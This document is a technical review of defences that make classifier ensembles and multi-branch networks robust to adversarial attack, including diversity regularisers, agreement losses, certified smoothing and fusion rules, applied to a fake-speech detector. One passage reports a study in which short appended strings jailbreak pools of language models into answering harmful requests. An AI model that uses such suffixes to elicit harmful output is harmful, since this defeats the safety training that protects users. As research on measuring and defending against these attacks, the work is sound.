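Weighting by disagreement added only 0.7 to 0.8 points under attack. Under projected gradient descent, plain adversarial training against the whole ensemble had already reached 56.36%, compared with 51.44% for the best earlier defence. Most of CEAT's lead therefore comes from how Li and colleagues set up adversarial training, and most of the rest from rewarding stable outputs.

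This test used only projected gradient descent and a close variant, so it is unknown how much disagreement contributes under AutoAttack. The gain may not carry over, because when Li and colleagues raised $\mu$, accuracy rose under those two attacks but fell slightly under AutoAttack and another strong attack. They also give no range over repeated training runs, so a difference of less than one point could be due to chance.

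The CEAT paper also doesn't compare the ensemble with a single network of the same total size, trained on the same kind of attacks, so it isn't clear that having three members helped at all. One practical advantage of CEAT is that it changes only the training. The finished ensemble averages its members' outputs, so an attacker has no checking rule to get around.

### Shared weaknesses in a pool of models

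An agreement loss might make each branch better while making all of them vulnerable to the same attack. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) propose measuring such shared weaknesses by how many different attacks it takes to fool most of a pool of models.

For one original input and a pool of $M$ models, let $V$ be a set of altered versions of that input. A model counts as fooled if at least one version in $V$ fools it. Systemic adversarial robustness is the size of the smallest set that fools at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the pool, divided by the number of models:

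$$\mathrm{SAR}_{1-\delta}=\frac{1}{M}\min\bigl\{|V| : V \text{ fools at least } (1-\delta)M \text{ models}\bigr\}.$$

When the target is to fool 80% of ten models, the value is 0.1 if one altered image fools eight of them. If every altered image fools only one model, an attacker needs eight images and the value is 0.8. The usual attack success rate, where the attacker targets each model separately, is the same in both cases.

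Finding the smallest set exactly is too slow for large problems, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for one input that fools as many models as possible, remove the fooled models and repeat the search on the rest. This method can overestimate the number of attacks needed, making a pool look safer than it is.

A classifier with several branches receives only one input at a time, so cross-checking stops an attack only if no single input can fool enough branches to decide the vote. Suppose four branches vote and an attacker must fool three. If fooling three takes at least two different inputs, the attacker cannot make the majority wrong.

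### What a shared teacher does

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used the measure to study distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. They first trained 20 varied classifiers on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images. A separate network then labelled 240,000 more images of digits, and the 20 classifiers continued training on those labels.

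After this training, the classifiers were easier to fool together. An attacker needed substantially fewer distinct inputs to fool 85% of them, although the success rate of attacks on individual classifiers did not change noticeably.

The 240,000 new training images that the classifiers shared, rather than their shared teacher, could explain much of the effect. The teacher was 99.5% accurate on MNIST, so its labels may have differed little from the true ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report no comparison with classifiers trained on the same images using the true labels or labels from different teachers.

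They found a similar pattern in language models. They trained several pools of models on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, then trained two of these pools further on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. The attacks added short strings of text to harmful requests and succeeded if the model gave a harmful answer. The table shows the average number of different strings needed. The figures for half of each pool are calculated from the study's normalised values.

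| Pool and target | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, all fooled | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Six models, half fooled | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Eight models, all fooled | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Eight models, half fooled | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

The more varied pool of eight models lost more from training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, while the pool of six, five of them from the Qwen family, lost more from training on Claude's outputs. But even before the six models shared a teacher, a single string could usually fool half of them, so a vote among them would already have been weak.

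Part of the decline may reflect weaker safety training rather than shared weaknesses. Further training can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests, and the study counts a model as fooled if it answers the unmodified request. In a pool of ten smaller models, training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs was accompanied by a 5.3% fall in individual robustness and a 15.0% fall in systemic robustness with a target of 85%. The larger fall in systemic robustness suggests that the models may also have come to share more weaknesses.

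### Teachers and agreement losses

Learning from one teacher is closely related to an agreement loss. *Mutual Modality Learning for Video Action Classification* (2020) uses a method called mutual learning, in which two networks train together with the losses

$$L_1=\mathrm{CE}(p_1,y)+\mathrm{KL}(p_2\,\|\,p_1),\qquad L_2=\mathrm{CE}(p_2,y)+\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_2).$$

Each network acts as the other's teacher, and the two KL terms make up the symmetric penalty. If one network stops changing, the other becomes a student with a fixed teacher. A shared teacher also makes students agree indirectly. If two students' probabilities for a class are each within 0.05 of the teacher's, they are within 0.10 of each other.

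The monoculture study differs from training branches to agree in two important ways. A good teacher's outputs are informative, so its students can't achieve a low loss by always outputting 50%, as Ma's branches nearly did. The students are also separate models, whereas AASIST3's branches use the same encoder and may already share many weaknesses. The study therefore gives reason for caution about agreement losses, but it did not test one.

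*NEO-KD* (2023) offers closer evidence from multi-exit networks, which have classifiers, called exits, at several depths so that the network can stop early on easy images. The exits share layers, so an attack on one can spread to the others, although they are not parallel branches. The experiments compared adversarial training alone with adversarial training that also taught every earlier exit to copy the last one.

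On CIFAR-100, with seven exits, the results were:

| Measure | Adversarial training | With copying of the last exit |
|---|---|---|
| Success of an attack on its target exit | 77.2% | 74.6% |
| Success of the same attack on the other exits | 23.7% | 33.4% |
| Average robust accuracy | 27.1% | 24.3% |

The figures for the target exit are averages over the seven exits. On average, copying made the exits slightly harder to fool with attacks aimed at them, but attacks spread to the other exits much more often. Robust accuracy, measured against an attack chosen to do the most damage across all exits, fell by almost three points. Unlike the MNIST experiment, this one has a control group without the shared teacher.

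Copying affected robust accuracy differently across datasets. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it lowered robust accuracy by about two points under each of two attacks. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version, robust accuracy fell by 1.1 points under one attack and rose by 0.7 under the other. On MNIST, it barely changed.

Training the exits to agree may have done harm here partly because of what they copied. On an altered image, each exit learned to match the last exit's output on that same image, even if the attack had made that output wrong. In another version, each exit's output on the altered image was trained to match the average of its own and its neighbours' outputs on the original. Attacks then spread to other exits 22.8% of the time, slightly less than with adversarial training alone. This version also gave the exits different teachers, so the improvement could have come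 from either change or both.

*Mutual Adversarial Training* (2021) uses the same precaution with two networks that learn from each other's outputs. Each network trains on images altered to make it misclassify them, but its target is the other network's output on the original image, because the altered image could cause errors in both networks. An agreement loss for a fake-speech detector would need a similar rule, comparing one branch's output on an attacked recording with another branch's output on the original. Otherwise, it could train the branches to reproduce each other's errors.

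## Training branches to differ

The opposite proposal is to give the branches different weaknesses. Suppose an attacker can fool each of four branches on every recording, but no single change to the audio fools two of them. Each branch alone would then have a robust accuracy of 0%, but a majority vote would have a robust accuracy of 100%, because at least three branches would classify any attacked recording correctly. All four could still agree on every ordinary recording.

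It is hard to train branches to have different weaknesses, because a training loss cannot cover every change that fools a branch. Developers instead add a term to the loss, called a diversity regulariser, that rewards some measurable difference between the branches, and hope that different weaknesses follow.

### What should differ

Developers have tried to make branches differ in their outputs, features, weights and gradients. Only the gradients with respect to the input directly show which small input changes harm a branch.

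Two branches can give different outputs and still have the same weaknesses. If branch B's score is always branch A's score plus 1, the two scores never match, but any change to the audio moves both by the same amount.

Comparing features can mislead in a similar way. Suppose A turns a recording into the features (3, 0), and B is a copy of A with the two features swapped, giving (0, 3). These vectors are perpendicular, so the branches are very different by the usual measure. But if the weights in B's next layer are swapped to match, B gives the same output as A on every recording. Anything that fools A then also fools B, even though their features and weights differ.

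If the branches' gradients are perpendicular, the small input change that most efficiently attacks branch A has almost no effect on branch B. Differences in outputs, features or weights can still help if the gradients also differ, but only testing with an attack can show whether they do.

The results of these tests depend heavily on whether the attacker knows the network's weights. A black-box attacker does not know them and often computes the attack on a stand-in model. Such an attack may fail just because the ensemble differs from the stand-in, even if the ensemble's members share many weaknesses. A white-box attacker knows the weights and can look for those shared weaknesses directly.

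### ADP and its re-evaluation

Rewarding every difference between the members' outputs would lower accuracy, because it would also reward wrong answers. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, therefore reward only differences in the probabilities that members assign to wrong classes. They call this method adaptive diversity promoting (ADP).

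For each training image, ADP removes the correct class from each member's probabilities and rescales the rest to a vector of length 1. These vectors are the columns of a matrix $M$. For $K$ members with class probabilities $p_k$ and average $\bar p$, the loss is

$$L=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{CE}(p_k,y)-\alpha\,H(\bar p)-\beta\ln\det(M^{\top}M).$$

The first term trains every member to classify correctly. $H$ is the entropy, which rises as the average spreads its probability over more classes. The determinant is 1 if the vectors are all perpendicular and 0 if any two are identical.

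Suppose the image shows a dog. One member gives cat 0.08 and frog 0.06, and another gives cat 0.06 and frog 0.08. The cosine between their vectors of wrong-class probabilities is 0.96, and the determinant is only 0.08. If the second member gave its remaining probability to truck and ship instead, the determinant would be 1. The entropy term keeps some probability on the wrong classes, because otherwise the best solution would give dog 100% and leave no wrong-class probabilities to diversify.

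This kind of diversity can help when members mistakenly favour different classes. Suppose an attack makes each of three members assign a probability of 0.6 to a different wrong class and 0.4 to the right one. The average is then 0.4 for the right class and 0.2 for each wrong one, so the ensemble is still correct. If the attack raises the 0.6 to 0.9, the right class averages 0.1 and each wrong class 0.3, so the ensemble is wrong.

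A detector that only chooses between genuine and fake cannot use ADP. With only one wrong class, each member's rescaled vector is the single number 1, so the determinant is zero whatever the members predict. The developer would first have to split "fake" into several classes, such as one for each speech generator in the training data.

Pang and colleagues tested an ensemble of three small networks on CIFAR-10 with white-box attacks. Under projected gradient descent with a perturbation size of 0.01, on pixel values from 0 to 1, ADP raised the ensemble's accuracy from 23.4% to 48.4%. Its error on unaltered images fell slightly, from 6.78% to 6.56%, although each member became a little less accurate.

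Tramèr and colleagues then attacked the networks that Pang and colleagues had released, and their accuracy under attack fell from 48.4% to 0%. Tramèr and colleagues were suspicious partly because ADP seemed to rival adversarial training. The original attacks had stopped before they converged, so a longer search would have found more images that fooled the ensemble. Tramèr and colleagues ran the search until it stopped improving, repeated it from new starting points, and added an attack that searches differently. Nothing in ADP's loss looked likely to hide gradients, so the weakness was in the original test. ADP had apparently made images that fool the ensemble slower to find without removing them.

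*Learning from Peers* combined the diversity methods with adversarial training in its AutoAttack comparison, so ADP's score of 36.05% there does not contradict this.

Two other ensembles in the same re-evaluation also failed. One trained each member on a slightly different task so that attacks would not transfer between members, but its accuracy under attack dropped from a reported 57% to under 5%. The other, EMPIR, took a majority vote among three networks that store their numbers with different precision. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' class probabilities and followed the gradient of the average, which cut EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5%. The attack worked without modeling the vote, which suggests that the three networks shared many weaknesses.

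### Learner collusion

A high diversity score can also be misleading on ordinary data. In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) studied ensembles trained on the loss of their merged output, as if they were a single network. They define diversity as the average loss of the members minus the loss of the ensemble. For squared error, this equals the average squared distance between the members' predictions and their mean.

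Take two members that both predict 9 when the right answer is 10. If one adds 5 to its prediction and the other subtracts 5, their average does not change:

| Predictions | Ensemble's prediction | Average squared error of members | Squared error of ensemble | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 14 and 4 | 9 | 26 | 1 | 25 |

The members look far more diverse in the second row but have learned nothing new. Jeffares and colleagues call such offsetting shifts learner collusion.

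To see when it arises, they trained ensembles on the average member loss minus $\beta$ times the diversity. With $\beta=0$, each member trains independently. With $\beta=1$, the loss is the ensemble's loss alone, so both rows of the table have a loss of 1 and nothing stops the members from drifting apart. With $\beta=0.9$, the second row has a loss of 3.5, so training would pull the members together. With $\beta=1.1$, its loss is −1.5 and keeps falling as the members move further apart. Jeffares and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of loss functions, the loss has no lower limit when $\beta$ is above 1.

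They looked for signs of collusion on four datasets where the task was to predict a number. As $\beta$ approached 1, diversity rose sharply, often to well above the ensemble's squared error. Removing each member's constant offset, which leaves the ensemble's predictions unchanged, eliminated about half of the diversity at $\beta=1$. Dropping some members at random after training did little harm at most values of $\beta$ but greatly increased the error near 1, because the remaining members' offsets no longer cancelled out.

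Joint training also made image classifiers less accurate. Across eight architectures tested on ImageNet, the accuracy of jointly trained ensembles was 4.2 to 13.6 percentage points below that of ensembles of independently trained members. On the smaller CIFAR datasets, joint training also widened the gap between training and test loss.

AASIST3's branches also train on one merged output, so they may have come to depend on one another in this way. That could be another reason the network did worse than guessing when Viakhirev and colleagues silenced all but one branch. The comparison is loose because Jeffares and colleagues studied averages of complete networks. In their experiments, collusion appeared mostly when $\beta$ was close to 1, so giving each branch some loss of its own might prevent it.

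Jeffares and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks. But adding a constant to a member's output does not change its gradient, so each of the two members in the table should have the same weaknesses in both rows.

### Diversity of gradients

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, penalised pairs of ensemble members whose loss gradients with respect to the image pointed in similar directions. The resulting ensemble was more accurate than an ordinary one under every attack they reported, but slightly less accurate on unaltered images. Adding training images that fool a fixed outside network helped further. The attacks were all black-box, so the results do not show how the ensemble would fare against an attacker who knows all its members.

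Against that attacker, even perpendicular gradients offer limited protection. Suppose $K$ linear branches have perpendicular gradients and are equally hard to fool. If the limit is on the attack's Euclidean length, fooling all of them takes a change $\sqrt K$ times as long as fooling one, or twice as long for four branches. Fooling three of the four, which is enough to win a majority vote, takes a change only 1.73 times as long as fooling one.

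Many image tests instead limit how much any single pixel can change, which may remove the benefit. The table shows the smallest successful attacks on two pairs of linear branches that take the same two numbers as input. Each branch starts with a score of 1, which the attacker has to bring to 0, and the two branches in each pair have perpendicular weight vectors.

| Weights of A and B | Length of change to fool A | Length to fool both | Largest single change to fool A | Largest single change to fool both |
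|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0.71 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the first pair, each branch reads a different number, so an attacker who may change every number by 1 can fool both branches as easily as one. In the second pair, the best changes against A and B conflict, so the attacker must be allowed to change each number by twice as much to fool both. If attacks are limited in how much they can change each audio sample, developers would therefore want branches that respond in opposite directions to the same samples, which an angle of 90° does not guarantee.

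### What smoothness adds

The gradient at the original input is also a poor guide to the gradient a short distance away if the network's output curves sharply. *TRS* (2021) illustrates this with two classifiers whose boundaries are perpendicular almost everywhere but run arbitrarily close together, as two jagged lines can. As a result, almost any input that crosses one boundary also crosses the other.

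The theory in *TRS* measures smoothness by $\beta$, the most that the gradient of the loss can change per unit of distance. If an attack of length $\epsilon$ moves at right angles to member B's gradient, a standard Taylor bound limits the rise in B's loss to $\beta\epsilon^2/2$. For an attack of length 0.5, this limit is 0.05 if $\beta$ is 0.4, so perpendicular gradients protect B. If $\beta$ is 8, the limit is 1, and perpendicular gradients may not protect B.

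The training method in *TRS* therefore penalises similar gradients and rewards smoothness. *TRS* reports that this method clearly outperformed six other ensemble methods, including ADP, under eight white-box attacks. These attacks are a much harder test than the black-box attacks used on the earlier gradient method, though any such result depends on how well the attacks searched for inputs that fool the ensemble.

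*DVERGE* (2020) diversifies weaknesses by example instead of measuring angles. It takes an image $x_s$, say of a dog, and alters it slightly until a layer inside member $j$ responds as it would to some other image $x$, say of a truck. The altered image $\tilde x_j$ still looks like a dog to a person. Deng and Mu give the loss for member $i$, which in simplified notation is

$$L_i=\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{CE}\bigl(f_i(\tilde x_j),\,y_s\bigr)\Bigr],$$

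where $y_s$ is the label "dog". Each member thus learns to classify images that mislead the others. The sum leaves out $j=i$, so no member trains on images that exploit its own weaknesses. The method spreads weaknesses among the members but does not directly remove them, and an attack on the whole ensemble can still combine them.

Making classifiers smoother can also make them less diverse. In *LOTOS*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024) trained three image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and limited how much each layer could stretch its input. This caps each network's Lipschitz constant $L$, its greatest sensitivity to changes in the input. Tightening the limit made each classifier more robust, but attacks also transferred more often from one classifier to another.

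They explain this with an inequality. If the losses of two models F and G both have a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$, then for attacks of size $\epsilon$ computed against F,

$$|R_F^{\text{attacked}}-R_G^{\text{attacked}}|\le 2L\epsilon+|R_F-R_G|,$$

where $R$ is a model's average loss. Suppose the two models have the same loss on unaltered images and $\epsilon$ is 0.03. With $L=10$, their losses under attack can differ by up to 0.6, but with $L=1$ by only 0.06. A small difference could mean that the attack fools both models, but also that it fools neither, so the inequality does not prove that attacks transfer more. The evidence for that is the experiment.

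A higher transfer rate does not always make an ensemble worse either, because Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues calculate that rate only over attacks that succeed on their first target. In a hypothetical case where 80% of attacks fool F and 30% of those also fool G, both fail on 24% of images. If smoothing cuts the 80% to 40% and raises the 30% to 50%, both fail on 20%. Smoothing then helps the ensemble, but less than it helps F alone.

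The two papers measure smoothness differently, and their findings are compatible. *TRS* considers how fast a gradient turns, and its training also pushes the networks' gradients apart. The *LOTOS* experiment limits how steep the networks can be, and its first part does nothing to make them differ. Such limits leave fewer ways to solve the task, so the networks may end up with similar solutions.

*LOTOS* tries to counter this layer by layer. It finds the directions that a layer in one member stretches most and feeds them to the corresponding layer in another member. If the second layer's output is longer than a set allowance, the method adds the excess to the loss, so an output of length 0.9 with an allowance of 0.5 adds 0.4. The method raised the robust accuracy of ensembles by 6 points under black-box attacks, and adding it to earlier methods improved them by up to 10.7 points.

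In a detector with a shared encoder, such a penalty would make the branches respond to different features, but it would not remove a weakness they share through the encoder.

*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, a later thesis (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025), uses the same effect to make a model forget some of its training data. The method works better when attacks computed on the original model transfer to a retrained one.

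### Branch Orthogonality Adversarial Training

Most diversity methods train separate networks. The four branches in *Two Heads are Better than One* share a first layer, which makes its design closer to that of AASIST3. But each branch is still a large image classifier, and the design uses the random routing described earlier instead of fusion.

The method, Branch Orthogonality Adversarial Training (BORT), trains the branches one after another and freezes the shared layer after the first. For branch $k$, the loss is

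$$L=L_{\text{clean}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{stable}}+\frac{\lambda_2}{k-1}\sum_{j<k}\bigl|\cos\bigl(h_j(x'),h_k(x')\bigr)\bigr|.$$

$L_{\text{clean}}$ is the usual classification loss on the original image $x$. $L_{\text{stable}}$ penalises differences between the branch's outputs on $x$ and on the attacked image $x'$. These two terms make up TRADES, a form of adversarial training. The last term is the diversity regulariser, in which $h_j$ stands for the features after the first block of layers in branch $j$. If the new branch's features have cosines of 0.6, −0.2 and 0.1 with those of the three earlier branches, the average of their absolute values is 0.3.

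This term compares features, so a branch could satisfy it by learning the same thing in a different arrangement, like the swapped copy described earlier. The researchers therefore tested directly whether the branches shared weaknesses. They attacked each branch with projected gradient descent and gave the altered CIFAR-10 images to all four. The table shows the percentage of these images that each branch still classified correctly.

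| Branch under attack | Branch 0 | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Branch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.8 | 63.9 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| 1 | 67.9 | 47.5 | 67.9 | 68.0 |
| 2 | 63.5 | 62.6 | 53.5 | 62.4 |
| 3 | 63.7 | 62.8 | 62.9 | 52.4 |

On average, the branch under attack classified 51.3% of the altered images correctly, and the other three classified 64.5% correctly. Compared with the whole network's 87.5% accuracy on unaltered images, that is a drop of 36 points for the attacked branch and 23 for the others. The other branches' drop was nearly two thirds as large, about the same ratio as among Hsu and colleagues' ten classifiers with a common encoder. The branches differ enough that some evidence for the correct class survives an attack on one of them. But none of these attacks targeted several branches at once, as an attacker facing a majority vote would.

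It is less clear how much the regulariser contributed to the difference. The researchers also attacked a branch that they had trained without it. The accuracies were 52.0%, 61.6%, 62.7% and 52.8%, but the paper is ambiguous about which four branches these belong to. If all four branches were trained without the regulariser, the three not under attack averaged 59.1%, five points below the figure for branch 0 in the table. If they are the BORT branches, an attack on an outside network damaged branches 0 and 3 almost as much as attacks aimed at them did.

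The robust accuracy of the whole network gives a clearer comparison:

| Training | Branches | Unaltered | Projected gradient descent | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 93.8 | 0 | 0 |
| TRADES | 1 | 86.6 | 51.0 | 49.8 |
| TRADES | 4 | 86.3 | 58.7 | 64.9 |
| TRADES with the regulariser | 4 | 87.5 | 59.3 | 65.8 |

Adversarial training raises the network's accuracy under attack from 0% to about 50%. Four branches with random routing add 15.1 points under AutoAttack. The regulariser adds only 0.9 points under AutoAttack and 0.6 under projected gradient descent.

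Even the 15 points are doubtful. AutoAttack is a harder test than projected gradient descent, so it should leave no more images correctly classified. This holds with one branch, but with four the network scores about six points higher under AutoAttack, which suggests that random routing disrupted the attack without making the network more robust. The transfer table supports this explanation, because a BORT branch under direct attack does no better than a single network trained with TRADES.

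An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly can also get around the routing easily. If the image fools one branch in four, each attempt has a 25% chance of reaching that branch, and the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 90%.

### Diversity of weights and inputs

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different weights are enough. The system protects a self-driving car's object detector against printed patches that hide objects, such as stop signs, from it. For each video frame, a small network generates ten versions of the detector from random numbers, so an attacker cannot know in advance which versions will be in use. Training penalizes correlation between the versions' weights.

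Wu and colleagues also scramble the image differently for each version. They divide the image into blocks of four by four pixels, shuffle the pixels inside each block, and train each version on its own scrambling. The table shows how often attacks using a patch on a stop sign succeeded, and the mean average precision (a standard score from 0 to 1) on ordinary images.

| Ensemble | Attack success | Precision score |
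|---|---|---|
| No diversity | 70.5% | 0.562 |
| Different weights | 61.3% | 0.544 |
| Different scrambling | 49.8% | 0.476 |
| Both | 19.5% | 0.424 |

Giving the branches different weights reduced the attack's success rate by only nine percentage points, and strengthening the penalty on correlated weights eventually stopped helping. Scrambling reduced the success rate more, and combining the two methods reduced it far more than either did alone. Scrambling was useless without retraining the detector, with the patch succeeding 83.4% of the time.

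The combined system initially lost accuracy because it kept any object that any version detected. Wu and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy, reaching 0.541, by having the system keep only the uncertain detections on which the versions disagree most. A patch that hides an object from some versions but not others causes such disagreement. The system also runs the original detector on the unscrambled image. Running ten versions takes about 13 times as long as running one detector.

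The patches in the table were designed against the undefended detector. Wu and colleagues also tried attackers who knew everything about the system except the random numbers in use. The best of these patches succeeded 25.7% of the time, compared with 19.5% for the original patch. That is encouraging, but these adaptive attacks may have been weak. Patches optimised against ten generated detectors fooled even the undefended detector only 22% to 33% of the time, while the original patch fooled it 72.8% of the time. The search evidently didn't find strong patches, and a better one might defeat both the defended and undefended detectors.

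The scrambling happens before any layer processes the image, so the versions receive different inputs, unlike AASIST3's branches. A comparable design for speech would need to alter the sound differently for each branch and probably give each branch its own encoder, which would make the detector much larger.

### A certified ensemble

Tests of this kind can only show that particular attacks failed. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) noted that earlier work on diverse ensembles had relied on existing attacks and offered no guarantees. In *CEAR*, Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) provide guarantees for an ensemble of five image classifiers. They train the members on noisy images and can vary the strength of the noise from member to member. Each member also learns from a teacher network's probabilities, softened to a different degree for each member.

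The guarantee comes from randomised smoothing. The system classifies many copies of an image, each with fresh random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and returns the most common answer. If that answer's share is at least $P$, with $P$ above one half, then no change to the image shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(P)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $P=0.9$, the radius $R$ is 0.64. This holds against any attacker, including one who knows the defence, apart from a small chance of error because $P$ is an estimate from a sample. It treats the ensemble as a single classifier, so it does not depend on why the members resist noise.

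Certified accuracy is the percentage of images that the system classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least the stated size. These are the CIFAR-10 figures when the ensemble gives more weight to its more robust members:

| Classifier | $\sigma=0.25$, radius 0.25 | $\sigma=0.25$, radius 0.75 | $\sigma=1$, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 59 | 22 | 11 |
| Earlier weighted ensemble | 61 | 30 | 16 |
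| CEAR, same noise for all members | 65 | 31 | 15 |
| CEAR, different noise for each member | 63 | 36 | 20 |

Varying the noise between members lowers certified accuracy by two points at the smallest radius and raises it by five at the two larger ones. This is some of the best evidence for diversity, because no future attack can overturn it. The gain is modest, though, and comes with a large loss of ordinary accuracy. With $\sigma=1$, the ensemble classifies only 47% of unaltered images correctly.

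Sadig and colleagues also ran white-box attacks, targeting one member at a time and measuring how often the attacks succeeded across the ensemble. When changes to each pixel value were limited to 0.03, 46% succeeded against CEAR with varied noise and 60% against the earlier ensemble. The 97% they report for a single network is not comparable, because those attacks were tested on the same network they targeted. An attack on all five members together would be a harder test.

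The certificates cannot fill that gap. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, and changing each by 0.03 makes a change with a Euclidean length of 1.66. At that radius, CEAR can guarantee the right answer for at most 15% of images.

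## Overruling the branch that disagrees

Viakhirev and colleagues recommend penalizing a branch that is confident when the others contradict it. The penalty could also apply when the detector makes a decision, as a fusion rule for limiting or overruling the outlier.

### Mean, median and majority vote

Suppose four branches each score a recording, with a positive score meaning "fake". The detector can merge the scores by taking their mean, their median or a majority vote. With four scores, the median is the average of the middle two.

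| Recording | Branch scores | Mean | Median | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake, one branch fooled | 1.0, 0.8, 1.2, −6.0 | −0.75 (genuine) | 0.9 (fake) | 3–1 for fake |
| Fake, two branches fooled | 1.0, 0.8, −6.0, −6.0 | −2.55 (genuine) | −2.6 (genuine) | 2–2 |
| Fake that only one branch recognises | −1.0, −1.0, −0.8, 5.0 | 0.55 (fake) | −0.9 (genuine) | 3–1 for genuine |

In the first row, the mean fails as soon as the attacker pushes the fourth score below −3, because the other three scores add up to 3. The median and the vote give the right answer no matter how low that score goes.

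Turning the scores into probabilities before averaging also limits the damage, because one branch can then move the mean of the four by at most 0.25. The four scores in the first row become probabilities of 0.73, 0.69, 0.77 and 0.002 that the recording is fake. Their mean is 0.55, so the detector still catches it.

A simple version of the recommended penalty would give branch $i$, with score $s_i$, the weight

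$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+|s_i-m_i|},$$

where $m_i$ is the median score of the other three branches. In the first row, the fooled branch is 7 points away from the median of the others, so its weight is 1/8. The other three have weights of 0.83, 0.83 and 0.71. The weighted mean is 0.64, and the detector catches the fake. However far the attacker lowers the fourth score, its weighted contribution stays above −1, while the other three contribute 2.36 in total.

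### Where overruling goes wrong

When two branches disagree, their scores alone are not enough to tell which one is wrong. Suppose branch A scores 3 and branch B scores −3. The recording could be a fake with B under attack, or a genuine one with A under attack. Any rule based only on the scores gives the same verdict in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong. The detector can flag the disagreement but cannot correct the error. The same argument applies to four branches when two are fooled. In general, correcting $t$ fooled branches from their scores alone requires at least $2t+1$ branches.

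The last row of the table shows the opposite problem. Only one branch, a specialist, recognises this fake, and both the median and the vote overrule it. The weighted rule does too, because it gives the specialist a weight of only 1/7 for being 6 points away from the median of the others. The defence therefore lets the fake through even though nobody has attacked the detector. Viakhirev and colleagues believe that B2 is a specialist of this kind on the A09 fakes, so the penalty they recommend could harm the "effective specialisation" they describe.

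A forger wants fakes to pass as genuine and gains nothing from having genuine recordings flagged as fake. The detector could therefore believe a lone branch that favours "fake" and distrust a lone branch only when it favours "genuine". Taking the maximum score does this and catches the fakes in all three rows, but it also raises more false alarms. If each of the four branches independently mistakes 2% of genuine recordings for fakes, the maximum raises a false alarm on 7.8% of them, while requiring three "fake" votes out of four does so on only 0.003%.

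### A network that finds the odd one out

A rule has more information if it compares the branches' features as well as their scores. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* describes a defence that learns to make this comparison. The researchers tested it on networks with three separate inputs, only one of which the attacker may change.

The first task was to name the action in a kitchen video from the EPIC-Kitchens dataset. Each answer combines one of 126 verbs with one of 331 nouns. The three inputs are the picture, the motion between frames and the sound. An ordinary network that concatenates the features of the three branches named 30.2% of actions correctly. Ten steps of projected gradient descent against any one input, with the other two untouched, cut this to 0.0%.

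Averaging the raw scores of three separate classifiers did no better, with accuracy falling from 27.6% to 0.0% in all three cases. This is the failure of the mean in the first row of the table above. The attacker also didn't need to know how the network merged its branches. The concatenating network's accuracy was still at most 0.4% when the researchers computed the attack against a classifier that used only one input and gave the altered input to the network.

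The defence adds an odd-one-out network, which takes in the features $z=(z_1,\dots,z_k)$ of all $k$ branches and outputs $k+1$ probabilities. The first $k$ are the probabilities that each input has been altered, and the last is the probability that none has. Its training loss is

$$-\Bigl[\ln o(z)_{k+1}+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln o(z_i^{*},z_{-i})_i\Bigr],$$

where $z_i^{*}$ stands for the features of an attacked input and $z_{-i}$ for the features of the others. The first term rewards the network for recognising an unaltered example, and the sum rewards it for identifying the attacked input in each of $k$ altered ones.

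A new fusion layer uses these probabilities as weights. It contains $k+1$ small networks. Each of the first $k$ leaves out one input, and the last uses them all. If $e_i$ is the output of the network that leaves out input $i$, the merged features are

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k+1}o(z)_i\,e_i(z).$$

Suppose the odd-one-out network gives a probability of 0.90 that the picture has been altered, 0.03 for the motion, 0.02 for the sound and 0.05 for no attack. The small network that uses only motion and sound then gets 90% of the weight. The altered picture can affect the result only through the other three networks, which share the remaining 10%.

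The researchers train on each example in its original form and in three attacked forms, one for each input. They compute every attack against the current version of the whole defended network, so the attacks change as the defence improves. Training updates the odd-one-out network and the fusion layers but not the feature extractors. The extractors therefore remain easy to fool, and the protection has to come from comparing them.

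The table shows the percentage of actions that each system named correctly. For the last row, the researchers trained a separate network without the attacked input for each case, which amounts to telling the system which input to ignore.

| System | Unaltered | Picture attacked | Motion attacked | Sound attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 30.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gating, trained on attacked inputs | 30.6 | 6.2 | 14.3 | 7.0 |
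| Odd-one-out fusion | 31.4 | 16.8 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| Told which input to ignore | – | 21.9 | 23.8 | 25.6 |

The defence recovered 77% to 93% of the accuracy of a system told which input to ignore, and it did not reduce accuracy on unaltered videos. (The paper's supplement gives 21.1% instead of 22.1% for attacks on the motion.) The gating network did much worse; it also trained on attacked inputs, but without an explicit odd-one-out task.

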